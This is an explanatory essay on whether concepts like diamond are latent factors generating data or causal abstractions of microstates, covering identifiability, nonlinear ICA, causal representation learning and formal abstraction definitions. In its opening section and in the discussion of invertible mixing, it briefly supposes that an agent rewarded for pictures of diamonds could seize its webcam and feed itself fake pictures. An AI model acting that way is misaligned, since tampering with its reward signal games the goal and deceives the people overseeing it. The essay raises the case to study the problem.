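# High-level concepts as causal abstractions or as latent factors

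## What it means to call diamond a latent factor or an abstraction

The diamond maximizer is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The puzzle is to write a program that makes an agent with practically unlimited computing power turn as much of the universe as it can into diamond. *Diamond maximizer*, an article on Arbital, a wiki about alignment theory, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, regardless of how many neutrons it has. The agent's score for a whole history of the universe is the total time (strictly, the spacetime interval) that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way.

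This exactness is the reason for choosing diamond. A designer who wanted an agent to promote happiness would have to work out what happiness is and also get the agent to aim at it. With diamond, only the second problem should remain, though Arbital argues that it is still extremely hard, since nobody knows how to write the program even with unlimited computing power. An exact definition can still be wrong. The rule above counts the central atom of neopentane, a flammable gas, as diamond because it bonds to four other carbon atoms. Arbital accepts any exact rule, as long as maximising it would produce something people recognise as diamond.

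The main remaining difficulty is ontology identification, which means finding what a goal refers to inside a world model whose basic terms are unknown or may change. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two kinds of ignorance. Designers may not know what diamonds are made of, as chemists did not before the discovery of the atomic nucleus. Or they may know what diamonds are but not know where diamonds appear in the agent's world model.

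AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, shows how bad this second kind of ignorance can be. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts the agent's next inputs, such as bits from a webcam. The designers can read those predictions because they know the format of webcam data, but they cannot interpret the rest of the program. It might contain an atom-by-atom simulation of the world, but there is no general rule for counting carbon atoms from the program's inner workings. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds does not help, because the agent could seize control of the webcam and feed itself pictures.

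Suppose instead that people can search the agent's world model. Arbital suggests several descriptions a designer might then use to pick out diamond, including "the causes of pictures of diamonds" and "things that are bound to four similar things". Roughly, a designer who uses the first treats diamond as a latent factor, something that lies behind the data and produces them, while one who uses the second treats it as an abstraction, a pattern in the arrangement of smaller things.

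A commenter on the article doubts that diamond is a good test case. The commenter argues that the example is so easy that it tempts people to specify a model of the world by hand and define diamond within it, which is a dead end for realistic goals. The commenter adds that an agent that had learned from its perceptions what a word refers to could apply the same learning again under a new physics. This is a good objection to hand-written definitions, but it doesn't settle what sort of variable the agent would have learned.

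### Variables, causes and interventions

A microstate is a complete setting of the low-level variables. For a lump of carbon, it is a full list of which atoms bond to which. A macrovariable is a high-level variable whose value is determined by the microstate, and many microstates can give it the same value. The temperature of a gas is the standard example, and one of the main examples in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) uses a more everyday example, the calories in a dish, computed from its grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein as Z = 4C + 9F + 4P. Nine grams of carbohydrate and four grams of fat both give 36 calories, so someone who knows only the calories cannot tell which one the dish contained.

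Microstates and macrovariables describe how things stand. To describe what brings about what, researchers use a structural causal model, a set of variables each computed from its direct causes and noise. Formally it has four parts:

- background variables U, whose values come from outside the model;
- variables V, which the model itself determines;
- one function for each variable in V, which takes the variable's direct causes and some of the background variables as inputs;
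- a probability distribution over U.

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example about insurance. A customer is equally likely to be insured by either of two companies. The company affects which of three plans the customer gets, and the plan affects whether a claim succeeds. Company 1 offers plan 1 with probability 0.4, and company 2 offers it with probability 0.1. Claims under plan 1 succeed with probability 0.9.

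An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes by replacing its function in the model with a constant. In the insurance example, observing that a customer holds plan 1 raises the probability that the insurer is company 1 from 0.5 to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8. Giving the customer plan 1, whichever company is involved, leaves that probability at 0.5. The chance of a successful claim is 0.9 in both cases. An intervention therefore affects what lies downstream of a variable but not what lies upstream, while an observation can change beliefs about both.

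### Hidden factors and what data can settle

A latent factor is an unobserved variable that a modeller assumes to generate the observed data through a mixing function. For example, when several people talk at once in a room, each microphone records a mixture of their voices. The voices are the latent factors and the recordings are the data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate the same idea with four mixed signals from which a statistical method recovers the four original sources.

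Recovery of this kind is possible only when the model is identifiable, meaning that the data, with unlimited samples, fix the model up to a stated set of harmless differences. The strict definition allows no differences at all. If θ stands for a model's parameters and P_θ for the distribution of data that they produce, the model is identifiable when

P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂.

A model is identifiable if different parameter settings never produce the same distribution of data. Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, the model is identifiable, because a long enough run of tosses reveals that probability. Now suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a hidden number z from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads whenever z is above zero. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio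 μ/σ. Setting both μ and σ to 1 gives heads about 84 per cent of the time, and so does setting both to 2. No number of tosses can distinguish the two settings, and a better estimation method would not help, because the problem is in the model.

The same trouble affects factor analysis, a classical technique that explains many measurements by a few hidden causes. When the factors are independent, equally scaled and follow bell curves, a modeller can rotate them into new factors and adjust the mixing to compensate, leaving the distribution of data unchanged. A psychologist could therefore infer quite different underlying traits from the same test scores. Some ambiguities are harmless, which is why the looser wording is useful. Independent component analysis avoids the rotation problem by assuming factors that do not follow bell curves. It still leaves the scale of each factor undetermined,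 but Hyvärinen and colleagues note that people usually do not consider this a problem.

### Two formulas for one concept

With these terms, the two views of diamond fit into two short formulas. In both of them z is the concept.

| | Latent factor | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | x = g(z) | z = τ(x) |
| What x stands for | Observations, such as the pixels of a photograph | The microstate, such as which atoms bond to which |
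| Starting point | The data, and the assumption that hidden factors produced them | The low-level variables and the causal model that governs them |
| Still to find | The factors z and the mixing function g | The state map τ and the high-level causal model that goes with it |

If diamond is a latent factor, the data follow from the concept, whereas if it is an abstraction, the concept is a summary of the microstate. A state map τ translates low-level states into high-level ones, and the resulting summary is a causal abstraction only if it preserves the low-level causal behaviour.

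Both views make assumptions that are easy to overlook. The latent-factor view assumes that there are definite factors to recover. Xia and Bareinboim observe that several of these may jointly explain a single image, that separating them is hard, and that the methods for doing so all require further assumptions, such as labels for some of the high-level variables or the ability to intervene. The abstraction view avoids this problem, but it assumes that someone has already listed the low-level variables. According to Xia and Bareinboim, most existing definitions of abstraction let a person check whether one given model is an abstraction of another, but in practice neither model is available.

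If g is invertible, a modeller can always rewrite x = g(z) as z = g⁻¹(x) and call g⁻¹ a state map, so the algebra alone does not distinguish the two views. They differ on whether the formula describes a process that generates data from the concept or a way to compute the concept from an existing state. The difference is clearer when τ is many-to-one and so has no inverse. In that case z does not fully determine x, and generating x requires more than z.

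Researchers do not always have to choose between latent factors and abstractions. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) use both. Ground-truth factors generate the activity inside a neural network, a second program turns that activity into a list of learned features, and human-interpretable concepts summarize groups of those features. The paper explicitly does not assume that these concepts coincide with the ground-truth factors. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) connects the two more closely. It presents a method for finding high-level latent factors from low-level observations alone, and the result is treated as a causal abstraction. A variable can therefore be a latent factor in the statistical sense, because nobody observes it directly, and also an abstraction in the causal sense.

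### A carbon atom with four possible bonds

A toy model, invented here as an illustration and not drawn from the literature, makes the formulas concrete. Take one carbon atom with four neighbouring carbon atoms. Four yes-or-no variables B₁, B₂, B₃ and B₄ record its bonds, with Bᵢ = 1 if the atom bonds to neighbour i and Bᵢ = 0 if it does not. A microstate is a setting of all four, for example (1, 0, 1, 1), and there are 2⁴ = 16 of them. The macrovariable D, for diamond, is 1 only when all four bonds are present:

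D = τ(B₁, B₂, B₃, B₄) = B₁ × B₂ × B₃ × B₄.

One microstate, (1, 1, 1, 1), gives D = 1. The other fifteen give D = 0, whether the atom is missing one bond or all four. The fibre of a high-level value is the set of low-level settings that map to it, so D has one fibre of size one and one of size fifteen. The model leaves out the geometry of the crystal, the neighbours' bonds and every element other than carbon, among other things.

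One alternative summary of the same atom is its number of bonds, N, which ranges from 0 to 4. These values correspond to 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 microstates, respectively. N determines D, but D = 0 is compatible with more than one value of N.

The atom also shows how alike the two views can look from the outside. Suppose that each bond is present with probability ½, independently of the others. Every microstate then has probability 1/16, and D is something to work out afterwards. Now tell the story in the other order. Some process first settles whether the atom is diamond, with D = 1 in one case out of sixteen. If D = 1, all four bonds form. If D = 0, the value of D does not determine the bonds, so the mixing function needs an additional random input u that picks one of the fifteen remaining microstates with equal probability:

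(B₁, B₂, B₃, B₄) = g(D, u).

Each of those fifteen has probability 15/16 × 1/15 = 1/16, as does the all-bonded state, so the data have the same distribution under both stories. A chemist who only recorded bonds could not find out whether diamondhood came before or after them, however many atoms she examined. The same holds for any distribution over the sixteen microstates, because a modeller can always draw D first and then the bonds given D. The chemist could tell the two stories apart only if somebody set a bond from outside or if she had evidence about how the bonds formed.

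Four positions on what diamond is start from here, and a person can hold more than one of them.

1. Diamond is a latent factor, a hidden cause that generates what observers see; this is the assumption behind causal representation learning as the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes it, a field that looks for causal variables among the factors that generated the data.
2. Diamond is a causal abstraction, a many-to-one summary of microstates that keeps their causal behaviour.
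3. Diamond is a summary that any good modeller of the same world would find, a claim that Wentworth and Lorell make precise by asking when one agent's hidden variables are sure to be a function of another's, given that both agents make the same predictions.
4. Diamond is one useful summary among many, and the right one depends on the purpose, much as a realistic diamond-making agent, in Arbital's description, would think about wings when doing aerodynamic engineering and about atoms when doing chemistry.

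## The case that concepts are latent factors that generate the data

A colour photograph 64 pixels wide and 64 pixels high contains 12,288 numbers, three for each pixel. If it shows a stone on a table under a lamp, most of those numbers follow from a few facts, such as whether the stone is diamond, what colour the lamp is, and where the lamp and the camera stand. On the latent-factor view, diamond is one of a few causes, along with lighting and camera angle, that explain many observations.

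*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) describes data as generated by drawing the factors z from a distribution P(z) and then drawing the observation x from P(x | z). Researchers call a learner's reconstruction of z disentangled if changing one factor in the world changes one coordinate of the reconstruction.

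Disentangled factors would be useful because they can be reused. A system with a separate coordinate for diamond could sort stones in a shop with unfamiliar lamps, since the new lamps would affect only the lamp coordinates. It could also work out what the same photograph would look like if the stone were graphite. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this on simulated images of a robot arm that presses touch-sensitive lights, where one light can switch on another. Varying the arm's coordinate alone moved only the arm in the generated pictures, but when the model also computed the effects of intervening on the arm, lights came on too. A designer who wanted an agent to make diamonds, and not pictures of diamonds, would want a coordinate like this to specify the goal.

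All this depends on whether the factors are identifiable, which they are in some models and not in others.

### When mixing is linear

The easiest case is linear independent component analysis (ICA), in which each measurement is a weighted sum of independent factors, x = As. The factor rotation problem disappears here as long as at most one factor follows a bell curve. This is because adding independent quantities tends to push the result towards a bell curve. For example, one die is equally likely to show any number from 1 to 6, but the total of two dice bunches around 7. A program can therefore try different weighted sums of the measurements and keep those whose distributions look least like a bell curve, because each of these sums contains a single factor.

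Hyvärinen and colleagues also give a short proof. If a rotated set of factors is still independent, certain second derivatives of the log density must be zero everywhere. Bell curves meet this condition under any rotation, because the second derivative of their log density is constant. For other distributions it varies, and only reordering the factors or flipping their signs meets the condition. The factors' order, sign and scale remain undetermined.

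### Why independence is not enough in nonlinear models

A stone and a lamp combine nonlinearly in a photograph, rather than as a weighted sum. The natural generalisation of linear ICA is therefore nonlinear ICA, where the data x are generated from the factors s by x = f(s), and f can be any smooth, invertible function. In this model, assuming that the factors are independent is no longer enough to identify them. Darmois gave the construction behind this result in 1952, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised it slightly in 1999.

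Take any two measurements x₁ and x₂, and define a new variable

z = P(x₂ < its observed value | x₁).

Suppose x₁ is height and x₂ is weight. Then z is the share of people of the same height who weigh less than a given person. Among people 1.6 metres tall, this share is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The same is true at every other height, so z is independent of height. Height and z together still determine weight, so replacing weight with z loses no information. Height and z therefore qualify as factors by the standard of independence.

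But starting from height was arbitrary. The same recipe works starting from weight, from any smooth blend of height and weight that leaves a second variable to rank, or from a blend of diamond content and lamp colour. A modeller can then stretch each variable to have any distribution she likes. As Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, she can match the distributions of the true factors exactly without having recovered the factors.

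Locatello and colleagues prove a version of this for disentanglement. If z has a density and two or more independent coordinates, then there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z almost everywhere. A learner who sees only x cannot tell whether z or f(z) produced it.

Bell curves again give the simplest example. Let z₁ be diamond content and z₂ lamp colour, each measured from its average, independent and with variance 1. Define

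f₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and f₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

"Diamond plus lamp" and "diamond minus lamp", each divided by √2, are also independent bell curves with variance 1. A model built on these two factors fits every photograph as well as the original if its mixing function undoes the change. The theorem extends this result to distributions that rotation changes, such as uniform ones.

This impossibility result is for arbitrary models. As Locatello and colleagues acknowledge, real images may still have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. They conclude that such a method needs built-in preferences among solutions, and that those preferences have to match how the data arose.

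### A large test of learning without labels

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the methods of the time had suitable built-in biases in practice. They trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, which would take about two and a half years on a single graphics processor. In a variational autoencoder, one neural network compresses an image into a few numbers (ten in this study) and another rebuilds the image from them. The team trained six methods on seven data sets of simple images, using six settings for how strongly each method pushed towards independent factors and 50 random starting points for each combination. They scored the results on six measures of disentanglement.

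On average, the choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in the scores, and method and setting together explained 59 per cent. The rest was due to the random starting point, so a lucky run with a bad setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

This would be tolerable if a practitioner could identify the lucky runs, but the measures of disentanglement require the true factors, or large numbers of labels for them, which she lacks. Scores that need no labels, such as how well a model rebuilds its images, showed no clear relation to disentanglement. The team also tried carrying good settings over from one data set to another. A setting chosen on one run did at least as well as a random choice 80.7 per cent of the time on the same data set and measure. The figure fell to 59.3 per cent with a different data set, and to 54.9 per cent, not much better than chance, when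 the measure was different as well.

The study also tested the claim that disentanglement speeds up learning. For each model, the team divided the accuracy of a classifier trained on 100 examples by its accuracy when trained on 10,000. Higher disentanglement did not reliably raise this ratio. This is weak evidence against the claim, because few of the models had disentangled the factors well. The study is now dated, and it covered only still images without labels. It did establish that good results from this kind of training owed a lot to luck and to labels used outside the training itself. Locatello and colleagues recommended looking at time, interaction and weak supervision instead.

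### Adding an auxiliary variable

One remedy is to observe something else that changes how the factors behave. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, call this an auxiliary variable, u. It might be the time of a recording, a class label, the sound that accompanies an image or the stimulus in a brain-imaging experiment. The factors must depend on u, but once u is known they must be independent of one another:

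log p(s | u) = q₁(s₁, u) + … + qₙ(sₙ, u).

The mixing function f stays the same for every value of u.

The example of the stone and the lamp shows why this helps. Suppose the photographs come from two rooms. In the first, diamond content and lamp colour both have variance 1. In the second, diamond content still has variance 1, but lamp colour has variance 4. The covariance of "diamond plus lamp" and "diamond minus lamp" is half the difference between the two variances, which is 0 in the first room and (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 in the second. The false factors therefore look independent in the first room, but their correlation in the second shows that they are not.

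This example allowed only rotations. For general nonlinear mixing, Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof for the case where each factor's density in room τ has the form

log p(sᵢ) = bᵢ(sᵢ) + λᵢ(τ) qᵢ(sᵢ),

so that the room affects only the number λᵢ(τ). The argument has four steps.

1. Write down the log density of an image in room τ. It is the sum of the expressions above for all the factors, plus a term for how much the mixing function stretches or squeezes space.
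2. Subtract the log density of the same image in a reference room. The stretching term and the bᵢ are the same in both rooms, so they cancel, and a weighted sum of the qᵢ remains (along with constants, which do not matter).
3. Suppose that a rival set of factors produces the same images in every room. Its weighted sums must equal the true ones, which gives one linear equation per room.
4. If there are more rooms than factors, and the rooms differ enough, solve the equations. Each rival quantity is a linear mixture of the true ones, and linear ICA can undo that.

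The learner recovers each qᵢ(sᵢ), which may contain less information than the factor sᵢ itself. In the simplest models, qᵢ(sᵢ) is the square of sᵢ, so the learner would know how far the lamp's colour is from average but not in which direction.

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner recover more under stronger conditions. They train a classifier to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs with u shuffled. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the features inside the classifier are the true factors, up to order and a separate invertible change of each one. The most demanding condition is that u affects the factors strongly and in varied ways. With n factors, at least 2n + 1 values of u must have effects that differ enough in a precise sense, so four factors need at least nine values. Normal distributions whose means and variances shift with u are too simple to meet this condition.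 Khemakhem and colleagues generalised the approach in 2020, and their proof for changing distributions requires the factors to be independent only once u is known.

Observations over time can also help identify the factors, without a label. If the stone and the lamp are independent processes, the state of one now is independent of the state of the other a second ago, or at any other delay. False factors would also have to be independent at every delay. Hyvärinen and Morioka proved in 2017 that this requirement rules them out when each factor depends on its own past strongly enough and in a sufficiently non-Gaussian way.

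Another approach is to restrict the mixing function, but the restriction can easily be too strong. For instance, if the function's matrix of derivatives is orthogonal at every point, the function must be a rotation or reflection plus a shift, so it can't mix the factors nonlinearly. Researchers have proved results under milder restrictions, such as each factor influencing only a few of the measurements.

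### Pairs from before and after an unknown change

A more basic limitation of ICA as a theory of concepts is that it treats the factors as independent, at least once u is known, although causes often affect one another. For example, a jeweller may choose whiter lamps for diamonds, so the stone influences the lighting. Causal representation learning tries to recover both these factors and the causal relations between them.

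Brehmer and colleagues do this with pairs of observations. In terms of the stone, a pair arises as follows.

1. Independent noise determines the factors z through a structural causal model, and the camera produces a picture x = g(z).
2. A random intervention picks one factor, or none, and gives it a new random value that does not depend on any other factor.
3. The noise for all the other factors stays as it was. Factors downstream of the change respond to it, and the camera takes a second picture, x̃ = g(z̃).

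The learner sees the two pictures and nothing else. Nobody labels the factors, or says which one changed.

The theorem is that two models produce the same distribution of pairs if and only if they are equivalent. Equivalence means that each factor in one model corresponds to one factor in the other,

z′ⱼ = φᵢ(zᵢ), where j is the new position of factor i,

with a separate smooth, invertible function φᵢ for each, and that the causal graph and mechanisms carry over too. The paper illustrates the remaining freedom with a row of dominoes. One model records whether the i-th domino from the front is standing, and the other records whether the i-th domino from the back has fallen. The two models differ in their order and labels but describe the same row.

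The proof compares the two models through the function φ that converts one model's factors into the other's. With n factors, describing the first picture takes n numbers, and giving the changed factor's new value takes one more. Pairs with the same target therefore lie on a surface of n + 1 dimensions inside a space of 2n. Different targets give different surfaces, and φ must map each surface in one model to a surface in the other, which pairs up the two models' factors. In both models, the new value of the changed factor is independent of everything in the first picture. If the factors are real numbers, this independence forces each factor to depend only on its counterpart in the other model. The two models' graphs and mechanisms must then agree.

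The theorem needs all of the following assumptions:

- Both models have the same number of factors, and every factor and its noise is a real number.
- The causal graph has no cycles, and every independence among the factors follows from the graph.
- The noise variables are independent of one another, have continuous densities and can take any real value.
- Given a factor's direct causes, its value is a smooth, invertible function of its noise.
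- The mixing function g is smooth, invertible and free of noise, so every factor leaves a trace in the picture.
- Each intervention changes at most one factor, and completely cuts it off from its causes.
- Every factor has some chance of being the one that changes, and some pairs contain no intervention.
- The noise of the factors that were not targeted is the same in both pictures.

Several of these fit diamond poorly. The theorem covers only real-valued factors, but in the toy model of the carbon atom, D is either 0 or 1. The angle of a camera that can travel all the way round a stone is a circular variable, and Brehmer and colleagues give a counterexample with circular variables, where a model in which one factor causes the other produces the same pairs as a model in which neither causes the other. The counterexample works because rotating a circle preserves an even distribution on it,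 while the only smooth changes that preserve an even distribution on a line segment are leaving the segment alone and flipping it.

The assumption about interventions matters just as much. Suppose someone changes the lamp but still takes the diamond into account when choosing the new one. Brehmer and colleagues show that in cases like this, "lamp" and "lamp plus diamond" can fit the pairs equally well. They say this assumption is probably the biggest mismatch with real systems.

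The assumption that g is invertible is perhaps the worst problem for the diamond maximiser. It means that different states of the world never produce the same picture. The assumption fails when a convincing fake looks the same as a real diamond, or when an agent feeds its own webcam a picture of one. The theorem then gives no guarantee, and no amount of training on such pictures will produce a coordinate that separates the real diamond from the fake. A designer would need observations rich enough to distinguish them.

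### How well it works on images

Brehmer and colleagues tested the idea with a neural network that learns the causal structure without an explicit graph. One of their three data sets closely resembles the photograph of the stone. The three factors in its 64 by 64 pixel images are the colour of an object and the colour and position of a spotlight. The researchers made six versions of this data set with different causal graphs. The table gives disentanglement scores, where 1 is perfect.

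| Data set | Causal model | Autoencoder that assumes independent factors | Autoencoder that ignores the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two abstract factors | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Object and spotlight | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Robot arm and lights | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The causal model also identified the factor that had changed in at least 96 per cent of cases, and one of the two methods for extracting its causal graph was correct on all three data sets. The second column is the most informative comparison, because that autoencoder was trained on the same pairs. It was also good at identifying which factor had changed, but it recovered the wrong factors because it assumed that they did not influence one another.

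These successes were limited. When the lights had discrete states instead of a continuous brightness, the model had difficulty separating them. In further tests on simple artificial data, it performed reliably with up to about ten factors, but less well with more. Brehmer and colleagues describe the setting as "currently far from practical".

*On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* (Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) relaxes some of these assumptions. It keeps the pairs, the invertible mixing and the interventions that cut a factor off from its causes, but it does not assume that the learner knows the number of factors or that each factor has its own intervention. An intervention can act on any group of factors at once, but the learner may then recover only a coarser version of the model.

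Li and colleagues also make clear that relying on pairs is a strong assumption. In many laboratory experiments, for instance in biology, researchers have one batch of measurements from before an intervention and another from after it, but cannot match individual measurements across the two. They do know which experiment each batch came from. Methods for this kind of data assume less about matching than methods that use pairs, but more about experiment labels. Pairs are a better fit for video or for records of an agent acting in the world, where something may change from one moment to the next.

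### Where the true factors come from

One objection to the evidence from images is that most of the test pictures come from renderers, programs that compute a picture from a list of settings. The true factors exist because a programmer put them there. In four of the seven data sets that Locatello and colleagues used, the image is a fixed function of the listed factors, and the other three add random colours or backgrounds to one of those four. Brehmer and colleagues chose the three factors in the spotlight images and imposed the causal graphs themselves. A high score therefore shows that a method can recover factors a programmer chose, but not that such factors generate data in the real world.

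The objection applies to how finely the factors are divided as well as to whether they exist. One programmer could write a renderer for carbon with a single control for how diamond-like the material is. Another could provide a control for the number of bonds per atom, and a third could provide one for every bond. Each renderer would have its own list of true factors, and a method that scored well against one list would score badly against another. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty that the underlying factors may be hard to identify in practice, particularly in data that people find harder to interpret than images. *Causal Machine Learning* notes more generally that many assumptions in the field cannot be tested with the data at hand, and some may not be testable with any data.

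The best reply is that interventions and time give the factors a basis outside the renderer. Brehmer and colleagues cite the view that causal variables are the aspects of a system that somebody can intervene on. If the lamp can change while the stone stays as it is, that is true of the lamp and the stone no matter who took the picture. The temporal patterns that auxiliary-variable methods rely on also occur in data that no programmer generated. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, variances that change over time seem to be prominent in brain recordings and natural video, and are closely related to the changing volatility of financial markets.

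This reply answers much of the objection, but two problems remain. The first is practical. Brehmer and colleagues doubt that real sequences will correspond exactly to a system before and after an intervention with all other noise unchanged. Also, nobody has a list of the true factors for a real video to score the results against.

The second is that the grain now depends on which interventions occur. If people only swap one whole stone for another, all the bonds change together and "which stone" behaves like a single factor. If somebody can set the bonds of the toy atom one at a time, the separate factors are B₁, B₂, B₃ and B₄, and D is computed from them. Interventions can show that a factor is more than a programmer's choice, but whether diamond is one of the factors depends on what people, or nature, can change separately.

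## The case that concepts are causal abstractions of microstates

A litre of gas contains about 10²² particles. A physicist can use temperature and pressure to predict how the gas will respond to heating, without knowing where each particle is. This works because almost all arrangements of the particles with the same temperature and volume produce the same pressure. On the abstraction view, diamond is the same kind of variable, because nearly all of the vast number of ways to arrange atoms into a diamond produce something that scratches glass.

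This gives a simple explanation of why scientists use high-level concepts. They mostly want to know what would happen if something changed, and a variable like temperature lets them predict that without tracking details that make no difference. The view also avoids some assumptions that caused problems for latent factors. Temperature can be calculated from the motion of the particles, so it doesn't need to be a hidden setting that generates that motion. A variable with only two values, such as D in the toy model of the carbon atom, is no harder to handle than a continuous one. The microstate also doesn't need to be recoverable from the concept, since a summary is supposed to lose information.

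Most summaries of a microstate are useless. A stone's microstate determines both its temperature and whether it has an even number of atoms, but nobody could predict or control anything by knowing whether the number is even. A theory of abstraction therefore needs a test that distinguishes useful summaries, such as temperature, from arbitrary ones. The main theory bases this test on interventions.

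### Intervening before or after translating

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) introduced exact transformations, which relate a low-level structural causal model to a high-level one. Each model has a list of allowed interventions, which normally includes doing nothing. The state map τ translates low-level states into high-level ones, and an intervention map ω does the same for interventions.

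Suppose somebody carries out a low-level intervention i and wants to know the high-level result. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe two routes to the answer:

1. Intervene, then translate. Work out what i does in the low-level model, and apply τ to the outcome.
2. Translate, then intervene. Use ω to find the high-level version of i, and work out what that does in the high-level model.

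The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if both routes lead to the same probability distribution for every allowed intervention:

τ(P_L^do(i)) = P_H^do(ω(i)).

One way to predict the effect of heating a gas is to change the motion of every particle and then compute the new temperature and pressure. If working directly with temperature and pressure always gives the same result, the particle-level calculation is unnecessary. Rubenstein and colleagues conclude that temperature and pressure then count as causal entities, not just as functions of the underlying causes. They add that a claim such as "raising temperature increases pressure" is meaningful only if the two methods always agree.

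The intervention map must also meet two conditions. First, every high-level intervention must be the translation of at least one low-level intervention, so that it corresponds to something a person could physically do. Second, the map must preserve order, so if one low-level intervention includes everything in another, its translation must include everything in the other's translation.

Preserving order stops the high-level model from describing an undisturbed system as one that somebody has intervened on. Suppose X₂ always equals −X₁ and the high-level variable is their sum. The sum is 0 when nobody intervenes, so translating "do nothing" as "set the sum to 0" can get all the probabilities right, even though nobody has set anything. Preserving order also lets someone who has carried out one intervention add another without the high-level model implying that she must undo the first.

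Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averages can pass the test. Imagine a building with n heaters and m rooms, where each room's temperature is a weighted sum of the heaters' outputs plus noise. The heaters may spread their heat very differently, but suppose that a unit of output from any of them adds the same total, a, to the temperatures of the rooms. Then

average temperature = (an/m) × average output + noise,

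and the two averages form an exact transformation of the full model. With two heaters, four rooms and a = 2, outputs of 3 and 1 raise the average temperature by 2 degrees, and so do outputs of 1 and 3. If one heater loses half its heat through an open window, however, the two settings have different effects even though their average is the same.

This result covers interventions that set all the heaters together, all the rooms together, or both, but not setting only one heater, because that doesn't determine the average output. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that all their examples would stop being exact if the low-level models allowed more interventions. Whether a high-level model is an abstraction of a low-level one therefore depends on which interventions are allowed.

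An exact transformation does not have to start from the most basic level of description, because applying one exact transformation after another gives an exact transformation. If D is an exact transformation of the bonds, and the bonds are an exact transformation of what the electrons do, then D is also an exact transformation of what the electrons do.

### How an exact transformation can hide a mismatch

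Beckers and Halpern object that this definition is far too permissive. Their argument uses two arbitrary models, such as a carbon atom that always has four bonds and a traffic light that is always red. In both models the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. If τ translates every state of the atom as "red", both routes lead to red with probability 1, so the traffic light is an exact transformation of the atom. Translating every state of the light as "four bonds" also makes the atom an exact transformation of the light.

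A convenient probability distribution can hide a mismatch in more realistic cases too. Suppose a chemist's samples contain only diamond and graphite, a form of carbon that conducts electricity and in which each atom bonds to three others. Her high-level model includes the rule that all carbon except diamond conducts. The rule fits all her data because atoms with two or fewer bonds have probability zero, but it may be wrong for carbon made of such atoms.

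To prevent this, Beckers and Halpern define a uniform transformation, which has to work for every probability distribution over the low-level background conditions. They prove that this is equivalent to a requirement without any probabilities. There must be a way to translate each low-level background condition u into a high-level one, τ_U(u), so that

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

for every u and every allowed intervention i. Here M_L(u, i) is the state that the low-level model reaches under those conditions, and M_H works the same way for the high-level model. The two routes now have to agree case by case, so the chemist's rule fails as soon as one possible atom has two bonds and does not conduct.

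Another response is to build the theory so that the objection does not apply. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) argues that its framework does this by requiring models to agree about interventions independently of the probabilities, so no choice of distribution can hide a disagreement.

Even a uniform transformation can relate two models with different causal structures, because a modeller can choose ω separately from τ. For example, two houses could have two lamps each. In one house, the second lamp copies the first, and the allowed interventions set the first lamp. In the other, the lamps are independent, but the allowed interventions always set both to the same state. If τ leaves the lamps' states unchanged and ω matches "set the first lamp" in one house with "set both lamps" in the other, then each house's model is a uniform transformation of the other's,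 although the first lamp controls the second in only one house.

Beckers and Halpern close this loophole by working out the translation of each intervention from τ:

1. List every low-level state that is compatible with the intervention.
2. Translate all of these states with τ.
3. If the result is exactly the set of states compatible with some high-level intervention, that is the translation. If not, the intervention has no translation, and the low-level model may not include it.

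In the toy model, for example, eight microstates are compatible with cutting bond 1. All of them have D = 0, so the translation is do(D = 0). The resulting definition, τ-abstraction, also requires every high-level state to be the translation of some low-level state, so the high-level model cannot contain possibilities that the low-level model lacks. This excludes the traffic light above, because no state of the atom maps to its green state.

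### Strong and constructive abstraction

A modeller can still get a τ-abstraction by excluding the interventions that would break it. Strong abstraction prevents this by requiring the allowed interventions to include every high-level intervention and every low-level intervention that has a high-level translation.

This is a demanding standard, as Beckers and Halpern show with the energy of an object near the ground. The low-level variables are its velocity v, height h and mass m, and the high-level variables are its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Setting only the mass leaves both energies free to take any value, since v and h could be anything, so "set the mass" translates to "do nothing". But changing the mass of an object with a given velocity and height changes its energy, so the two energies are not a strong abstraction. They become a τ-abstraction if every allowed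 intervention other than doing nothing sets the velocity, height and mass together.

Diamond fails in the same way. Of the eight microstates compatible with forming bond 1, one has D = 1 and seven have D = 0, so forming the bond doesn't restrict D and again translates to "do nothing". But if the other three bonds are already present, forming bond 1 turns the atom into diamond, while doing nothing does not. D can be an abstraction of the four bonds if people set all four together, but it is not a strong abstraction. The problem is more with the standard than with diamond, because adding a missing bond is sensible.

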